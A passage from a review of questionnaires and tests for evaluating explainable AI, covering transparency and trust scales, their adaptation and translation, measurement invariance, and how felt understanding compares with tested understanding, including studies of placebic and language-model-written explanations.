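Hein and colleagues define transparency as users having the information they want about a technology, especially what it is doing, how it reaches its results and why. They dispute most researchers' assumption that a higher transparency score is better. They argue that people can get more information than they want, and that a score for perceived transparency doesn't show whether users have enough information.

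Their TechTra Scales therefore come as a pair, with ten matching items each. One perception item is "It seems transparent to me how the technological product works", and its counterpart on the need scale begins "It should be transparent to me". Other items cover why the product behaves as it does, how accurate it is, what personal data it uses, what it will do next and how far the user can trust it. People rate each item from 1 to 7. The designer can compare the two scores overall or item by item.

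In the first study, 191 people rated a washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot. They found the washing machine the most transparent and the chatbot the least, and their need for transparency was highest for the chatbot and lowest for the washing machine. But across people, perceived transparency and the need for it were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.09. Someone who finds a product opaque doesn't necessarily want to know more about it, so a researcher can't infer one score from the other. The need scale correlated at 0.63 with the Demand for Explainability Scale, an earlier seven-item measure.

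In the second study, 23 user experience professionals tried the scales and found them easy to use (6.04 out of 7). They were also fairly willing to adopt them (5.26). Nine wanted to understand better why people answered as they did, so Hein and colleagues added open questions. The study is evidence that the scales are practical, but it doesn't show that the scores are valid.

In the third study, 73 people talked to a humanoid robot that guessed their age and identified a flower. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, which explained to some participants, but not others, how it had reached its answers. Perceived transparency averaged 4.69 with explanations and 3.96 without, while need averaged 5.87 and hardly differed between the groups. The gap between need and perception was about 1.2 points with explanations and 1.9 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

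The gap between perception and need is a fairly precise score because the two were nearly unrelated in this study too. Its reliability is about 0.86, compared with 0.06 for the difference between satisfaction and understandability in the fake-review study.

The answers to individual items are the most useful part for a designer. People most wanted to know how far they could trust the robot (6.45) and what personal data it used (6.22). They were least interested in how it worked (5.26), which was the subject of the explanations and is what most XAI methods are designed to show.

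People who heard the explanations also gave higher ratings on all ten items, including those on how to use the robot and what it would do next. Hein and colleagues take the overall result as a sign that the scale is sensitive. But an explanation of how a robot guesses ages contains little about its next action, so part of the increase may come from a better general impression. Their analyses suggested a single component for each scale, which is another reason not to read too much into differences between items. Reliability was between 0.79 and 0.93 in the second and third studies.

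Comparing need with perception has a further problem, because equal scores do not necessarily mean that the need is satisfied. A 5 for perception means that people somewhat agree that something is clear, while a 5 for need means that they somewhat agree that it ought to be. A large shortfall in perception is easier to interpret than a surplus. Hein and colleagues suggest that the comparison can reveal a product that is too transparent, but people may score a washing machine high on perception and low on need because it is easy to understand and they rarely think about it. Those scores would not be a reason to make the machine harder to understand.

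People may also not know what information they need. An applicant who has never heard that a bank could use marital status has no reason to want information about it. Hein and colleagues accept this, and they don't intend the scales to measure whether a technology is actually transparent or to rank products by quality. They also didn't study high-stakes decisions, where people's needs may be very different from their needs when chatting with a robot about flowers.

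### The scales side by side

| Scale | What it measures | What people rate | Items | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Satisfaction | An explanation | 8 | Developers' own evaluations | Unsuitable for groups without an explanation |
| Silva and colleagues' survey | Transparency, usability, simulatability | An agent and its explanations | 30 | 286 people; related to trust and performance | Long; short version needed validation |
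| Vilone and Longo's questionnaire | Explanation quality | The output of an XAI method | 12 | 59 people rated explanations with an adapted version | Adapted version missed a difference that showed up in paired choices |
| Subjective Information Processing Awareness | Feeling able to perceive, understand and predict | A system's use of information | 6 | 317 and 230 people; reliability 0.91 to 0.93 | No experiment or factor analysis in these studies |
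| Perceived System Predictability | Feeling able to predict | A system's behaviour | 6 | 200 and 200 people; one factor; reliability 0.96 | Did not register added randomness |
| Feature Understandability Scale | Perceived understanding of inputs | One feature | 8 or 9 | 1,440 people; two factors; reliability 0.84 to 0.92 | Mixes understanding with approval |
| TechTra Scales | Perceived and wanted transparency | Any technology | 10 + 10 | 191, 23 and 73 people; one component each; reliability 0.79 to 0.93 | Equal scores need not mean a satisfied need |

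The sample sizes can make the evidence look broader than it is, because the 1,440 people rated only nine features and the 191 people rated only three products.

### Which scale for which question

To find out which of two finished explanations customers like better, a researcher can use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale with its wording unchanged. If the explanations are very similar, a question asking customers to choose between them is worth adding. To find out whether having an explanation is better than having none, the researcher needs items about the system, which people can answer whether or not they saw an explanation. The perception half of TechTra, the information processing awareness scale and the predictability scale all qualify. The predictability scale is the best choice for measuring whether loan officers feel they know what the AI will do with the next application.

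Before a team has anything to show participants, the need half of TechTra can help it decide what to explain, and the Feature Understandability Scale can help it decide which inputs to use. Silva and colleagues' survey suits studies of agents that make suggestions. For longer exchanges with a system that answers questions, the XEQ Scale is closer to what participants experience. The System Causability Scale is an option for studies about causes if the researcher can first collect evidence for it. Hoffman's checklist comes before any of these, because there is little point in asking participants to rate an explanation that an expert would reject.

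Many of these ratings overlap, so a study rarely needs more than one or two of the scales. A team that used TechTra, the awareness scale and the predictability scale together would ask each participant at least 22 questions, and the three scales might give much the same result.

None of the user scales can establish whether an explanation accurately describes how the model works, or whether people who feel they understand are right. An explanation could get high ratings even if it gave a short credit history as the reason for a decision when the model had relied on marital status.

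The scales also contain little about what people can do with an explanation. None focuses on whether a refused applicant has learned what to change before reapplying or has found grounds for contesting the decision. The System Usability Scale and the acceptance models don't cover this either, so a researcher who wants to know will have to write new items or, better, observe what applicants do next.

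## What happens when a validated questionnaire is reworded or moved to AI

A researcher can reword a validated questionnaire from another field instead of writing new items, but its validation may not carry over. Trust is the best construct for checking whether it does, because researchers measured it more often than anything else in the studies that Mangold and colleagues reviewed, and several teams have retested the most popular trust scale on AI.

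### Two trust scales

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the Trust between People and Automation scale in 2000. According to *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), they analysed words linked to trust in machines, found one cluster for trust and one for distrust, and drew 12 items from them. Seven items are favourable, such as "The system is reliable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Respondents rate each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

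In the original work, trust and distrust correlated at −0.95 to −0.96, so Jian and colleagues treated them as opposite ends of one dimension. On that basis, some later researchers reverse the scores on the five unfavourable items and average all 12. Others calculate separate scores for trust and distrust.

Hoffman's trust scale has eight items with five answer options each. Only one item, about being wary of the AI, is unfavourable. Hoffman's group took the items from existing scales, including Jian's, but Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) point out in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* that the group gave no evidence of validity for this new combination.

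### Good and bad AI on video

Three members of that team, led by Perrig, had already tested both scales in 2023 on an AI that valued real estate. Jian's items formed two factors, and the researchers had to remove items from both scales to get an acceptable fit. But the AI always worked well, so participants had no reason to distrust it.

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with preregistered hypotheses and 1,485 adults in the United States. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, with the AI working in one video and failing in the other. The working car drove safely through a city, while the failing one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The working chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the failing one answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, people filled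 in the trust scales, with "system" and "tool" changed to "AI".

The 2025 publication covers only Jian's scale, and the 2024 account of the same data covers both. Together they give these results for how well each model fits the answers:

| Model | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold | 0.06 or less | 0.08 or less | 0.95 or more |
| Jian, one factor, 12 items | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.887 |
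| Jian, two factors, 12 items | 0.103 | 0.051 | 0.952 |
| Jian, two factors, 10 items | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.961 |
| Hoffman, one factor, 8 items | 0.073 | 0.021 | 0.986 |

The single dimension that Jian and colleagues proposed missed all three thresholds. Two factors, one for trust and one for distrust, did much better but still missed the first threshold by a wide margin. Hoffman's scale narrowly missed one of the three. Reliability was good throughout, at 0.94 for Jian's trust items, 0.88 for the distrust items and 0.95 for Hoffman's scale.

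In 2024, Scharowski and colleagues recommended dropping two of Jian's items. "I am familiar with the AI" was only weakly related to the other items, and "I am wary of the AI" loaded about equally on both factors. The 2025 publication keeps all 12 items. Dropping the two items slightly improved one fit index and slightly worsened the other two, but researchers who followed the earlier advice now have scores from a different version of the scale.

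The statement about being wary is also the only unfavourable item in Hoffman's scale, and the team kept it there. An item can therefore fit well in one scale and badly in another.

Scores on both scales differed widely between good and bad AI. On Jian's trust items, the good chatbot averaged 4.57 and the bad one 2.00, while the good car averaged 4.10 and the bad one 2.06. Average distrust was 2.31 for the good chatbot and 4.81 for the bad one, and 2.90 and 4.95 for the cars. This is useful evidence that scores on the reworded items still depend on how an AI behaves, but the test was undemanding, as was the XEQ pilot's comparison of good and poor versions. The videos contained no explanations of the AI's decisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scales can detect an explanation's effect.

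### Is distrust more than a lack of trust?

Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70 in the experiment, or about −0.77 after correction for random error, which is much weaker than −0.95. Much of the correlation comes from differences between the videos, because bad AI both lowered trust and raised distrust. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

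All the trust items are favourable and all the distrust items are unfavourable, so answering habits alone could have produced the two factors, as they could have in Chen and Eickhoff's study of search engines. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but think that theory supports two constructs. On this view, distrust is more than the absence of trust, because trust goes with calm and positive emotions and distrust with fear and suspicion.

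They also asked people about their feelings and found some support for this view. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust. If the distrust score were simply the trust score reversed, the second correlation would have been −0.41. Negative feelings correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust.

I don't think these four numbers settle much.

A habit of choosing high numbers regardless of the question would slightly raise every correlation. If it added 0.12 to the two correlations involving positive feelings and 0.07 to the two involving negative feelings, the same pattern would appear even if distrust were the exact opposite of trust.

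Each AI in the videos was either entirely good or entirely bad, which also gave people little reason to feel trust and distrust at once. A better test would show an AI that is good at some tasks and bad at others. It would also word some distrust items favourably, for example "Nothing about this AI makes me suspicious". If those items still grouped with the other distrust items, wording couldn't be the reason for the second factor.

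*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports similar results from a separate team. Two groups of 270 people read short descriptions of AI applications, including a self-driving car and a virtual assistant. The AI performed well or badly in the first study and acted with more or less integrity in the second. Jian's items again formed two factors, and in the first study the wariness item again belonged to both. The researchers also couldn't rule out an effect of wording.

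They nevertheless averaged all 12 items into one trust score, partly because the whole scale had a reliability of 0.94. That is a weak reason, since even a scale that mixes readability with trust can be reliable. So two teams that found much the same factor structure give opposite advice on scoring, and readers of a study that used Jian's scale need to check which advice it followed.

### When an explanation should create distrust

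The choice of scoring matters for explanations. Scharowski and colleagues cite an argument by Jacovi and colleagues that XAI should increase trust in trustworthy AI or distrust in untrustworthy AI, rather than trust in general. Yet they also quote an estimate that only 6% of papers on people's interaction with AI measure and report distrust.

Suppose loan officers who have used the bank's AI for a while rate each trust item 5 and each distrust item 2. The bank then adds the panel that shows how much each factor counted, and the officers discover that marital status weighs heavily in some refusals. They still trust the AI with most applications, so their trust ratings stay at 5, but their distrust ratings rise to 5.

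With the distrust items reverse-scored, the combined score falls from 5.42 to 4.17. It would have fallen just as far if the officers' suspicion had stayed the same and they had lowered each trust answer by about two points. A researcher who sees only the combined score can't tell a specific, justified suspicion from a general loss of confidence. The trust items alone would show no effect of the panel.

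A low trust score is ambiguous too. An officer who started yesterday has no basis for trusting or distrusting the AI, while a colleague may have caught it making mistakes. Both could score low on Hoffman's scale. The bank should give the new officer more information about the AI, but it should fix the AI to address the colleague's distrust. Separate scores for trust and distrust can help here, even if the statistical evidence hasn't settled whether they are two constructs, because a researcher can always combine the scores later.

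### From "the system" to "the AI"

More than half of publications that use trust questionnaires modify the items, according to an estimate cited by Scharowski and colleagues, and few researchers check the scale again afterwards. Replacing even one noun can change what people rate. A loan officer who reads "The system is reliable" may think of the website and how often it crashes. If the item is "The AI is reliable", the same officer may think of the recommendations, or of news reports about AI.

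Other words can change meaning from one AI system to another, even when the wording stays the same. "Provides security" is about physical safety when the AI drives a car, but its meaning is unclear for a chatbot that compares mice with elephants. "Deceptive" may suggest a misleading display on a factory machine, but a deliberate lie by a chatbot.

Scharowski and colleagues gave every participant the new wording, so their results show that the reworded scale works tolerably but don't isolate the effect of the rewording. A researcher could measure that effect by randomly giving half of the participants items that say "the system" and the other half items that say "the AI". This is worth checking because rewording can have large effects, as it did in the plain-language version of the information processing awareness scale.

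### Dropping items

Researchers often shorten scales to save time, and they usually keep the items that correlate most strongly with one another. The second half of *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* describes a three-item version of Jian's scale for studies that measure trust repeatedly. The items cover whether people are confident in the AI assistant, find it reliable and can trust it. The researchers chose them largely for their correlations with the rest of the scale and with people's intention to use the AI.

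The short scale has a reliability of 0.97, which implies an average correlation of more than 0.9 between its items. It contains three versions of nearly the same question. In two further studies with new participants, it detected differences in both performance and integrity, and it predicted intentions about as well as the full scale. It is probably a good choice for tracking general trust over an hour of work.

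The three items used in the study leave out the full scale's five distrust items and its item on integrity. Officers who had learned about the AI's use of marital status would have no item on which to report a specific suspicion. The validation of the full scale therefore can't support a claim about distrust in this study.

### Translating the System Causability Scale

Translation changes every word of a questionnaire, so translators follow a procedure to keep the meaning. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (Attanasio and Mortezapour, 2025) describes one for the System Causability Scale, the ten-item scale modelled on the SUS. Two bilingual experts independently translated the scale into Italian, and the researchers resolved the differences. A third translator, who hadn't seen the original, translated the result back into English, and the scale's main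 developer compared that version with the original.

Fifteen experts then classified each item as necessary, useful but not necessary, or not necessary. The content validity ratio summarises their votes:

ratio = (experts who call the item necessary − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

The content validity ratio is 1 if every panelist considers an item necessary and 0 if exactly half do. The minimum for a panel of 15 was 0.49, which takes 12 votes. Attanasio and Mortezapour removed the item stating that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly, which scored 0.08, or about eight votes.

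The experts may have disliked the item itself rather than its translation, because it asks respondents to guess how other people would cope, which is an odd way to measure their own understanding. In that case, the English scale has the same weak item. The other nine items passed the vote, but only two of them reached 0.78, a common minimum for expert ratings, on a second index for simplicity, transparency and relevance. Attanasio and Mortezapour accepted 0.60 as the minimum.

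They also reworded three items after the vote, and one of the changes looks like a mistake. In the original, respondents say whether they could change the level of detail on demand. The final Italian item means roughly "I was able to adjust the level of detail according to the requests received", which sounds like a statement by someone who gives explanations. The translation back into English couldn't have revealed this because it was done before the rewording. Five students then thought aloud while answering the questionnaire, which led to only minor changes.

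With nine items, the researcher divides the total by 45 instead of 50, but the resulting scores aren't quite comparable with the English ones. The Ottawa doctor who gave the Framingham tool 0.86 would have given it 0.84 without the omitted item if the answer to that item had been a 5, and 0.89 if it had been a 3. Attanasio and Mortezapour leave the scale's reliability to later studies, and they report no ratings of an actual explanation. The Italian version is a carefully prepared draft, and its scores still need testing.

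### How a difference in meaning becomes a difference in trust

Even a good translation or adaptation can fail if groups interpret an item differently. A scale has measurement invariance if it measures the same construct in the same way in each group. On a trust scale, for example, people with equal trust would then have the same average score in every group.

Suppose a bank gives four trust items to loan officers and to applicants it has refused, and the two groups trust the AI equally. The officers read "predictable" as praise, but many applicants agree with that item because they expect the AI to refuse them again.

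| Item | Officers | Refused applicants |
|---|---|---|
| I can trust the AI | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| The AI is reliable | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| I am confident in the AI | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| The AI's outputs are very predictable | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.25 |

The applicants now appear to trust the AI more than the people who work with it do. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 within each group, this false difference has a *d* of 0.31. With about 160 people per group, the bank would have an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant, and a larger sample would raise that chance rather than correct the error.

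Factor analysis can reveal the problem, because it treats each answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The intercept is the answer expected from someone with average trust, if the researcher sets average trust to zero. Here it is a point higher for applicants on the fourth item. Researchers test for such differences in four steps, each stricter than the last:

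| Level | What must be the same in every group |
|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor |
| Metric | The loadings as well |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well |
| Strict | The error variances as well |

If the fit gets clearly worse at one step, the scale lacks that level of invariance. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, which the bank's scale would lack.

As a first step, Scharowski and colleagues (2024) fitted the models separately to each of the four videos. Hoffman's scale fitted well in nearly every case, but the ten-item version of Jian's scale fitted properly only for the bad chatbot. Separate fits test whether a scale's structure holds for each video, but not whether its loadings and intercepts are equal across videos. A difference in average trust between cars and chatbots could therefore still come partly from items such as "provides security" working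 differently for the two.

Age can cause the same problem as occupation or language. *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?* adapts an adult scale on the general tendency to trust technology, because most trust measures rely on language and reasoning unsuited to children. Comparing children's scores with adults' would require evidence that the simpler items work the same way as the originals.

### Starting again with language models

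The alternative is to build a scale for the new technology. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues (2025) did this for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*. They started from a technical framework for evaluating LLMs and wrote one item for each of eight properties. Every item begins "I trust my primary LLM will", where the primary LLM is the one the respondent uses most. Respondents answer from 0 to 10.

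The 752 British users who answered rated secure handling of personal data lowest, with an average of 5.9, and performing well across topics highest, with an average of 7.9. Jian's scale has no item on personal data, so a reworded version would not have measured what these users trusted least. The new scale also covers harmful content, legal compliance and clear explanations of how responses are generated.

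Yankouskaya and colleagues explored the questionnaire's structure in half of the sample and tested it in the other half. One factor fitted reasonably well (CFI 0.96, RMSEA 0.09), but only after they allowed a few items to correlate beyond what that factor explained. Reliability was 0.90. All four levels of invariance held between men and women, so a difference in their averages is unlikely to come from the items working differently for the two groups. They didn't test invariance across languages, occupations or different language models.

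Yankouskaya and colleagues' scale is meant to measure how people judge a language model's qualities. They distinguish this judgment from trust, which is a person's willingness to rely on the model. But every item starts with "I trust", and they compared the scores with personality, competence and patterns of use rather than with a trust scale, so the distinction rests on theory. They also recruited only people who used a language model almost daily or relied on it significantly, which excludes anyone who stopped using these models because they distrusted them.

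This scale may suit AI better, but no experiment has yet shown that its scores fall when a model gets worse. The videos provided that evidence for both older scales.

New scales also make studies harder to compare. A review cited in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* had counted 30 scales for trust in technology by 2021. De Duro and three co-authors (2025) have since built another for language models, based on a theory of trust between people, and tested it on 1,000 Americans. Their scale scores closeness to the model and reliance on it separately, while Yankouskaya and colleagues' scale gives a single score, so results from the two can't simply be combined.

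### Adapting a scale and checking it

For many teams, an adapted scale is still the best option. The reworded version of Jian's scale did not measure a single dimension, but a 2008 study of ordinary automation had already found this problem with the scale. The items remained reliable, and scores changed strongly when the AI was bad. There is no such evidence for an item that a team writes just before its study, even if it fits the application perfectly.

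The team should change as little as possible and keep all the items where it can, since other researchers can calculate a shorter score from a full set of answers but can't recover answers nobody collected. Jian's scale with two scores is the better choice for a study in which some explanations ought to make people suspicious. If the only question is how much people trust an AI, Hoffman's scale is simpler, and it fitted the data better.

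Scharowski and colleagues advise checking the scale's quality in each new study before interpreting the scores. A team with several hundred participants can test the factor structure and, if it wants to compare groups, measurement invariance. A team with only a few specialists can do neither, so it has to rely on a short pilot and on publishing the answers to each item, as it would with ad hoc items.

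## Felt understanding and tested understanding

Even a perfect questionnaire about how well people feel they understand an AI system would measure only that feeling. Everyone could read the items as intended, the answers could contain no random error, and a given score could mean the same for a loan officer as for a refused applicant, but a bank would still have to test its officers to find out whether they understand the system as well as they feel they do.

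### Four combinations

In this example, the bank's AI refuses most applicants with a short credit history. The bank asks officers whether they understand the AI, then has them predict its decisions on new applications.

| | Predicts the AI well | Predicts the AI badly |
|---|---|---|
| Feels they understand | Has noticed that the AI refuses people with short credit histories | Has read a fluent explanation about income and thinks income decides everything |
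| Feels they don't understand | Has picked up the pattern but thinks real understanding means knowing the mathematics | Found the explanation confusing and is guessing |

An officer who is wrongly confident about income is the biggest risk, because they see no reason to ask for help. One who has learned the pattern without trusting it may waste time double-checking but does less harm.

The bank needs both scores for each officer, because two averages can't show how many officers are in each cell. If 60 of 100 officers feel they understand and 60 pass the test, they could be the same 60 people. Or 40 officers could feel they understand but fail, while another 40 pass but don't feel they understand.

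People can be wrong about their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they know how bicycles and zips work until they have to explain them in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a similar result for XAI by Chromik and colleagues. After reading explanations, their participants felt they understood a model but predicted its decisions on new cases poorly. They rated their understanding lower after taking a test.

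### How researchers test understanding

Researchers often have people predict an AI's output, a task called forward simulation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. The AI looked for a peak or a valley in one part of each line, and a heatmap highlighted the part it had used. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then classified 20 more without it. The researchers chose this task so that participants couldn't rely on common sense to succeed, as they might when predicting loan decisions.

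Researchers can also plant faults for people to look for. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built biases into the data behind a job-matching algorithm. They then had 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers use a dashboard to find the most disadvantaged group.

Counterfactual questions test whether people know what would have changed an outcome, for example whether the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $500 more a month. They are particularly relevant to applicants, who usually care more about what would have changed their own outcome than about predicting the AI's decisions on other people.

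Finally, researchers can ask people to explain the system in their own words. Verheyden and colleagues used six open questions in a nine-question test, because people can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question or recognise it without being able to produce it. Open answers take more work to score. In this study, two researchers independently scored a tenth of the answers and agreed fairly well (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and one of them scored the rest.

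### Tests need evidence too

Verheyden and colleagues knew of no validated test of how people understand fairness metrics, so they wrote their own. Such a test can have the same problems as an ad hoc rating item.

One of these problems is random error. Someone who would be right 70% of the time in the long run can easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 20 predictions. If all 20 predictions were equally hard, the averages and standard deviations that Baer and colleagues published imply that their test's reliability was roughly 0.85 among people who saw fully correct heatmaps but only about 0.2 among those who saw the least correct ones. Most people in the second group were close to guessing, so the differences between their scores were mostly due to luck.

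Tests can also cover too little. Among the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 classifications. Only 12 of these 23 could name the rule the AI used, while nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule but been unable to state it, but a researcher who had used only one of the two tests would have reached a different conclusion about them.

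The choice of test can change which explanation performs best. In the French credit study by John-Mathews, people given the feature chart did slightly better on questions about how the algorithm worked, but people given the table of points did better on questions about what they could do to change the outcome. Xuan and colleagues point out that correctly predicting a model's output doesn't establish that someone understood the explanation.

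Some tests of understanding may not measure it. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI's help. Some saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values for each feature that would have changed the AI's prediction. This group's estimates were closer to the true prices than those of people without explanations, and Röber and colleagues concluded that the group understood the model better. But the AI's price was on the screen, so the group could have done better by staying closer to it. When people later had to predict the AI's price without seeing it, no kind of explanation helped.

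### Explanations without information

The clearest way to test whether explanations can raise felt understanding without improving tested understanding is to give people explanations that contain no information. Ellen Langer and colleagues used such explanations in ordinary requests in 1978. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new. Researchers call such uninformative reasons placebic.

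In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same with an app that recommended meals. Users of the placebic version read that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Users of the real version read that the algorithm used their age, weight and height to work out calorie needs and nutritional values. Ten people used each version, and another ten used the app without explanations. The table shows how many in each group agreed with three statements.

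| Statement, shortened | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel I have understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| The app's explanations made the algorithm more understandable | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |

The groups were tiny and everyone had a background in IT, so the difference between 8 and 6 isn't meaningful. But felt understanding was much higher with placebic explanations than with none, even though those explanations contained only what people could have inferred from their instructions.

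The explanations may also have affected what people did. Participants were planning meals for their mother, who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. Eiband and colleagues suggested that future studies compare real explanations with placebic ones, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of being given a reason.

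### Preferring one explanation and deciding better with another

A year later, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared ratings with decisions. Participants judged whether the fat content of a meal was above a certain level, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. The AI explained its advice either by listing the ingredients it had recognised or by showing four similar meals. Of the 102 people in the analysis, 65 saw both kinds of explanation.

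People trusted the AI more when it explained its recommendations by listing ingredients than when it showed similar meals (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5), and 63% preferred the ingredient lists. Their ratings of how well they understood the recommendations did not differ significantly between the two. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% of the time with ingredients. A designer who went by people's preferences would therefore have chosen the explanation that left them missing more of the AI's errors.

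Having either explanation, rather than none, raised both felt understanding, from 3.67 to 3.84, and the share of correct answers, from 68% to 74%.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that results from prediction tests did not carry over to real decisions. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions instead of making their own. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, so the test didn't show that one would help people catch errors. They also trusted the AI more when the explanation showed similar meals, while people making real decisions trusted it less. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but they can ignore it when making their own.

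### Learning when to claim a pension

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, December 2025) combined a placebic comparison with a proper test. Its 189 participants chose the age at which people should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension, to get the most money over their lifetimes. An online calculator supplied the right answers.

Participants first practised on ten cases and, after each one, saw the best ages to claim benefits. A third got no explanation. Another third got a placebic one, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The rest got what the researchers call an actionable explanation, for example that this person would live a long time and so should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then did ten test cases without explanations, with a cash bonus for accuracy.

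| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice (years) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

People given actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people given placebic ones. They also earned significantly higher bonuses than people given no explanation, but the difference in errors between these two groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). An equivalence test confirmed that people given placebic explanations performed about as well as people given none.

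Participants then rated the AI agent on a seven-point scale. The three satisfaction statements covered whether they enjoyed the agent, were satisfied with its explanations and enjoyed working with it. Satisfaction was statistically equivalent for placebic and actionable explanations, to within half a point. The same group's earlier study of chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), had a similar result, with actionable explanations leading to higher puzzle scores but no significant difference in satisfaction.

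The evidence about felt understanding is less clear. Participants also rated what the researchers call explanatory power, on a scale that included the statement "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better." These ratings were about 0.3 standard deviations higher for actionable explanations. The difference was not significant, but the ratings were not close enough to count as equivalent either. With 63 people per group, the study had only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The difference in test errors was about 0.6 standard deviations. The better explanations may therefore have raised ratings of explanatory power too, but with a smaller effect than on test errors.

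Ratings of explanatory power also correlated with test errors, at −0.32, so participants who made fewer errors tended to rate the explanations higher. But participants saw their errors and bonuses after every test case and gave their ratings at the end. Someone who had just earned a good bonus could easily have concluded that the explanations had helped.

The study tested whether people had learned about pensions, not whether they understood how an AI model worked. The researchers think their findings may apply most strongly to AI that teaches.

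### When ratings follow test results

Baer and colleagues also measured felt understanding, using items adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They had shifted some heatmaps so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area matched what the AI had used.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average share of correct predictions | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
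| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

Guessing would have given 50%. Nobody in the bottom two groups got more than 75% right, yet well over a third of them felt that they understood the AI. Felt understanding did fall as the heatmaps got worse, so the ratings were of some use for comparing explanations.

Among people with fully correct heatmaps, the ratings correlated with prediction accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43, but in the other groups most correlations were close to zero. Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be informative only when explanations are correct. But in the two groups with the least correct heatmaps, the test was so unreliable that even a perfect measure of understanding would have correlated with it at only about 0.5. The 85% group is better evidence for their suggestion, because its test scores had a reliability of about 0.67 and most of the ratings were still unrelated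 to them.

In the fairness study by Verheyden and colleagues, participants' ratings of their own understanding followed their prior familiarity with fairness metrics rather than their test scores. Most participants found the most disadvantaged group, even though the median test score was only 43%. They could evidently use the dashboard to find a bias without understanding much about the metrics on it.

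People can sometimes judge their own understanding quite well. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who wrote software with a coding agent and people who used a chatbot. The agent users understood their code less well and generally said so. Across participants, felt and tested understanding were positively correlated. People who let an agent write their code probably know that they haven't read all of it, whereas a loan applicant who reads a placebic letter has no such clue that something is missing.

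### Explanations written by language models

A language model can produce a fluent explanation of almost anything, so it is particularly important to test whether people learn from one or just like it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts from XAI methods, with and without an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanation, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the model's predictions from 3.76 to 4.01.

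Truss and colleagues didn't test understanding or include a placebic text, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the content. The explanations had six parts, but people spent only about 5% longer on pages that included them, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, so they may not have read the text closely. In one explanation, people also read that heatmaps like the one on the screen had made factory inspectors more accurate, which could raise trust without helping anyone understand the model.

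*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025) tested participants' understanding of a board game, black holes and sleep rather than AI decisions. The 277 participants chatted with a language model for up to 15 minutes. For some, the model had instructions to keep checking what the person understood and to adapt its explanations.

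People who used the model with these instructions rated it higher for such behaviour than people who used it without them (4.1 against 3.7 out of 5). But the two groups answered nearly the same share of comprehension questions correctly (74.6% with the instructions and 75.1% without), and their felt understanding was also nearly the same (3.8 and 3.7). Felt and tested understanding agreed in this case, while the rating of how well the model explained would have been a misleading measure of understanding. Both groups felt that they understood much more after the chat than before it, but they took the test only afterwards, so the study can't show how much of that gain was real.

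### Should researchers drop the ratings?

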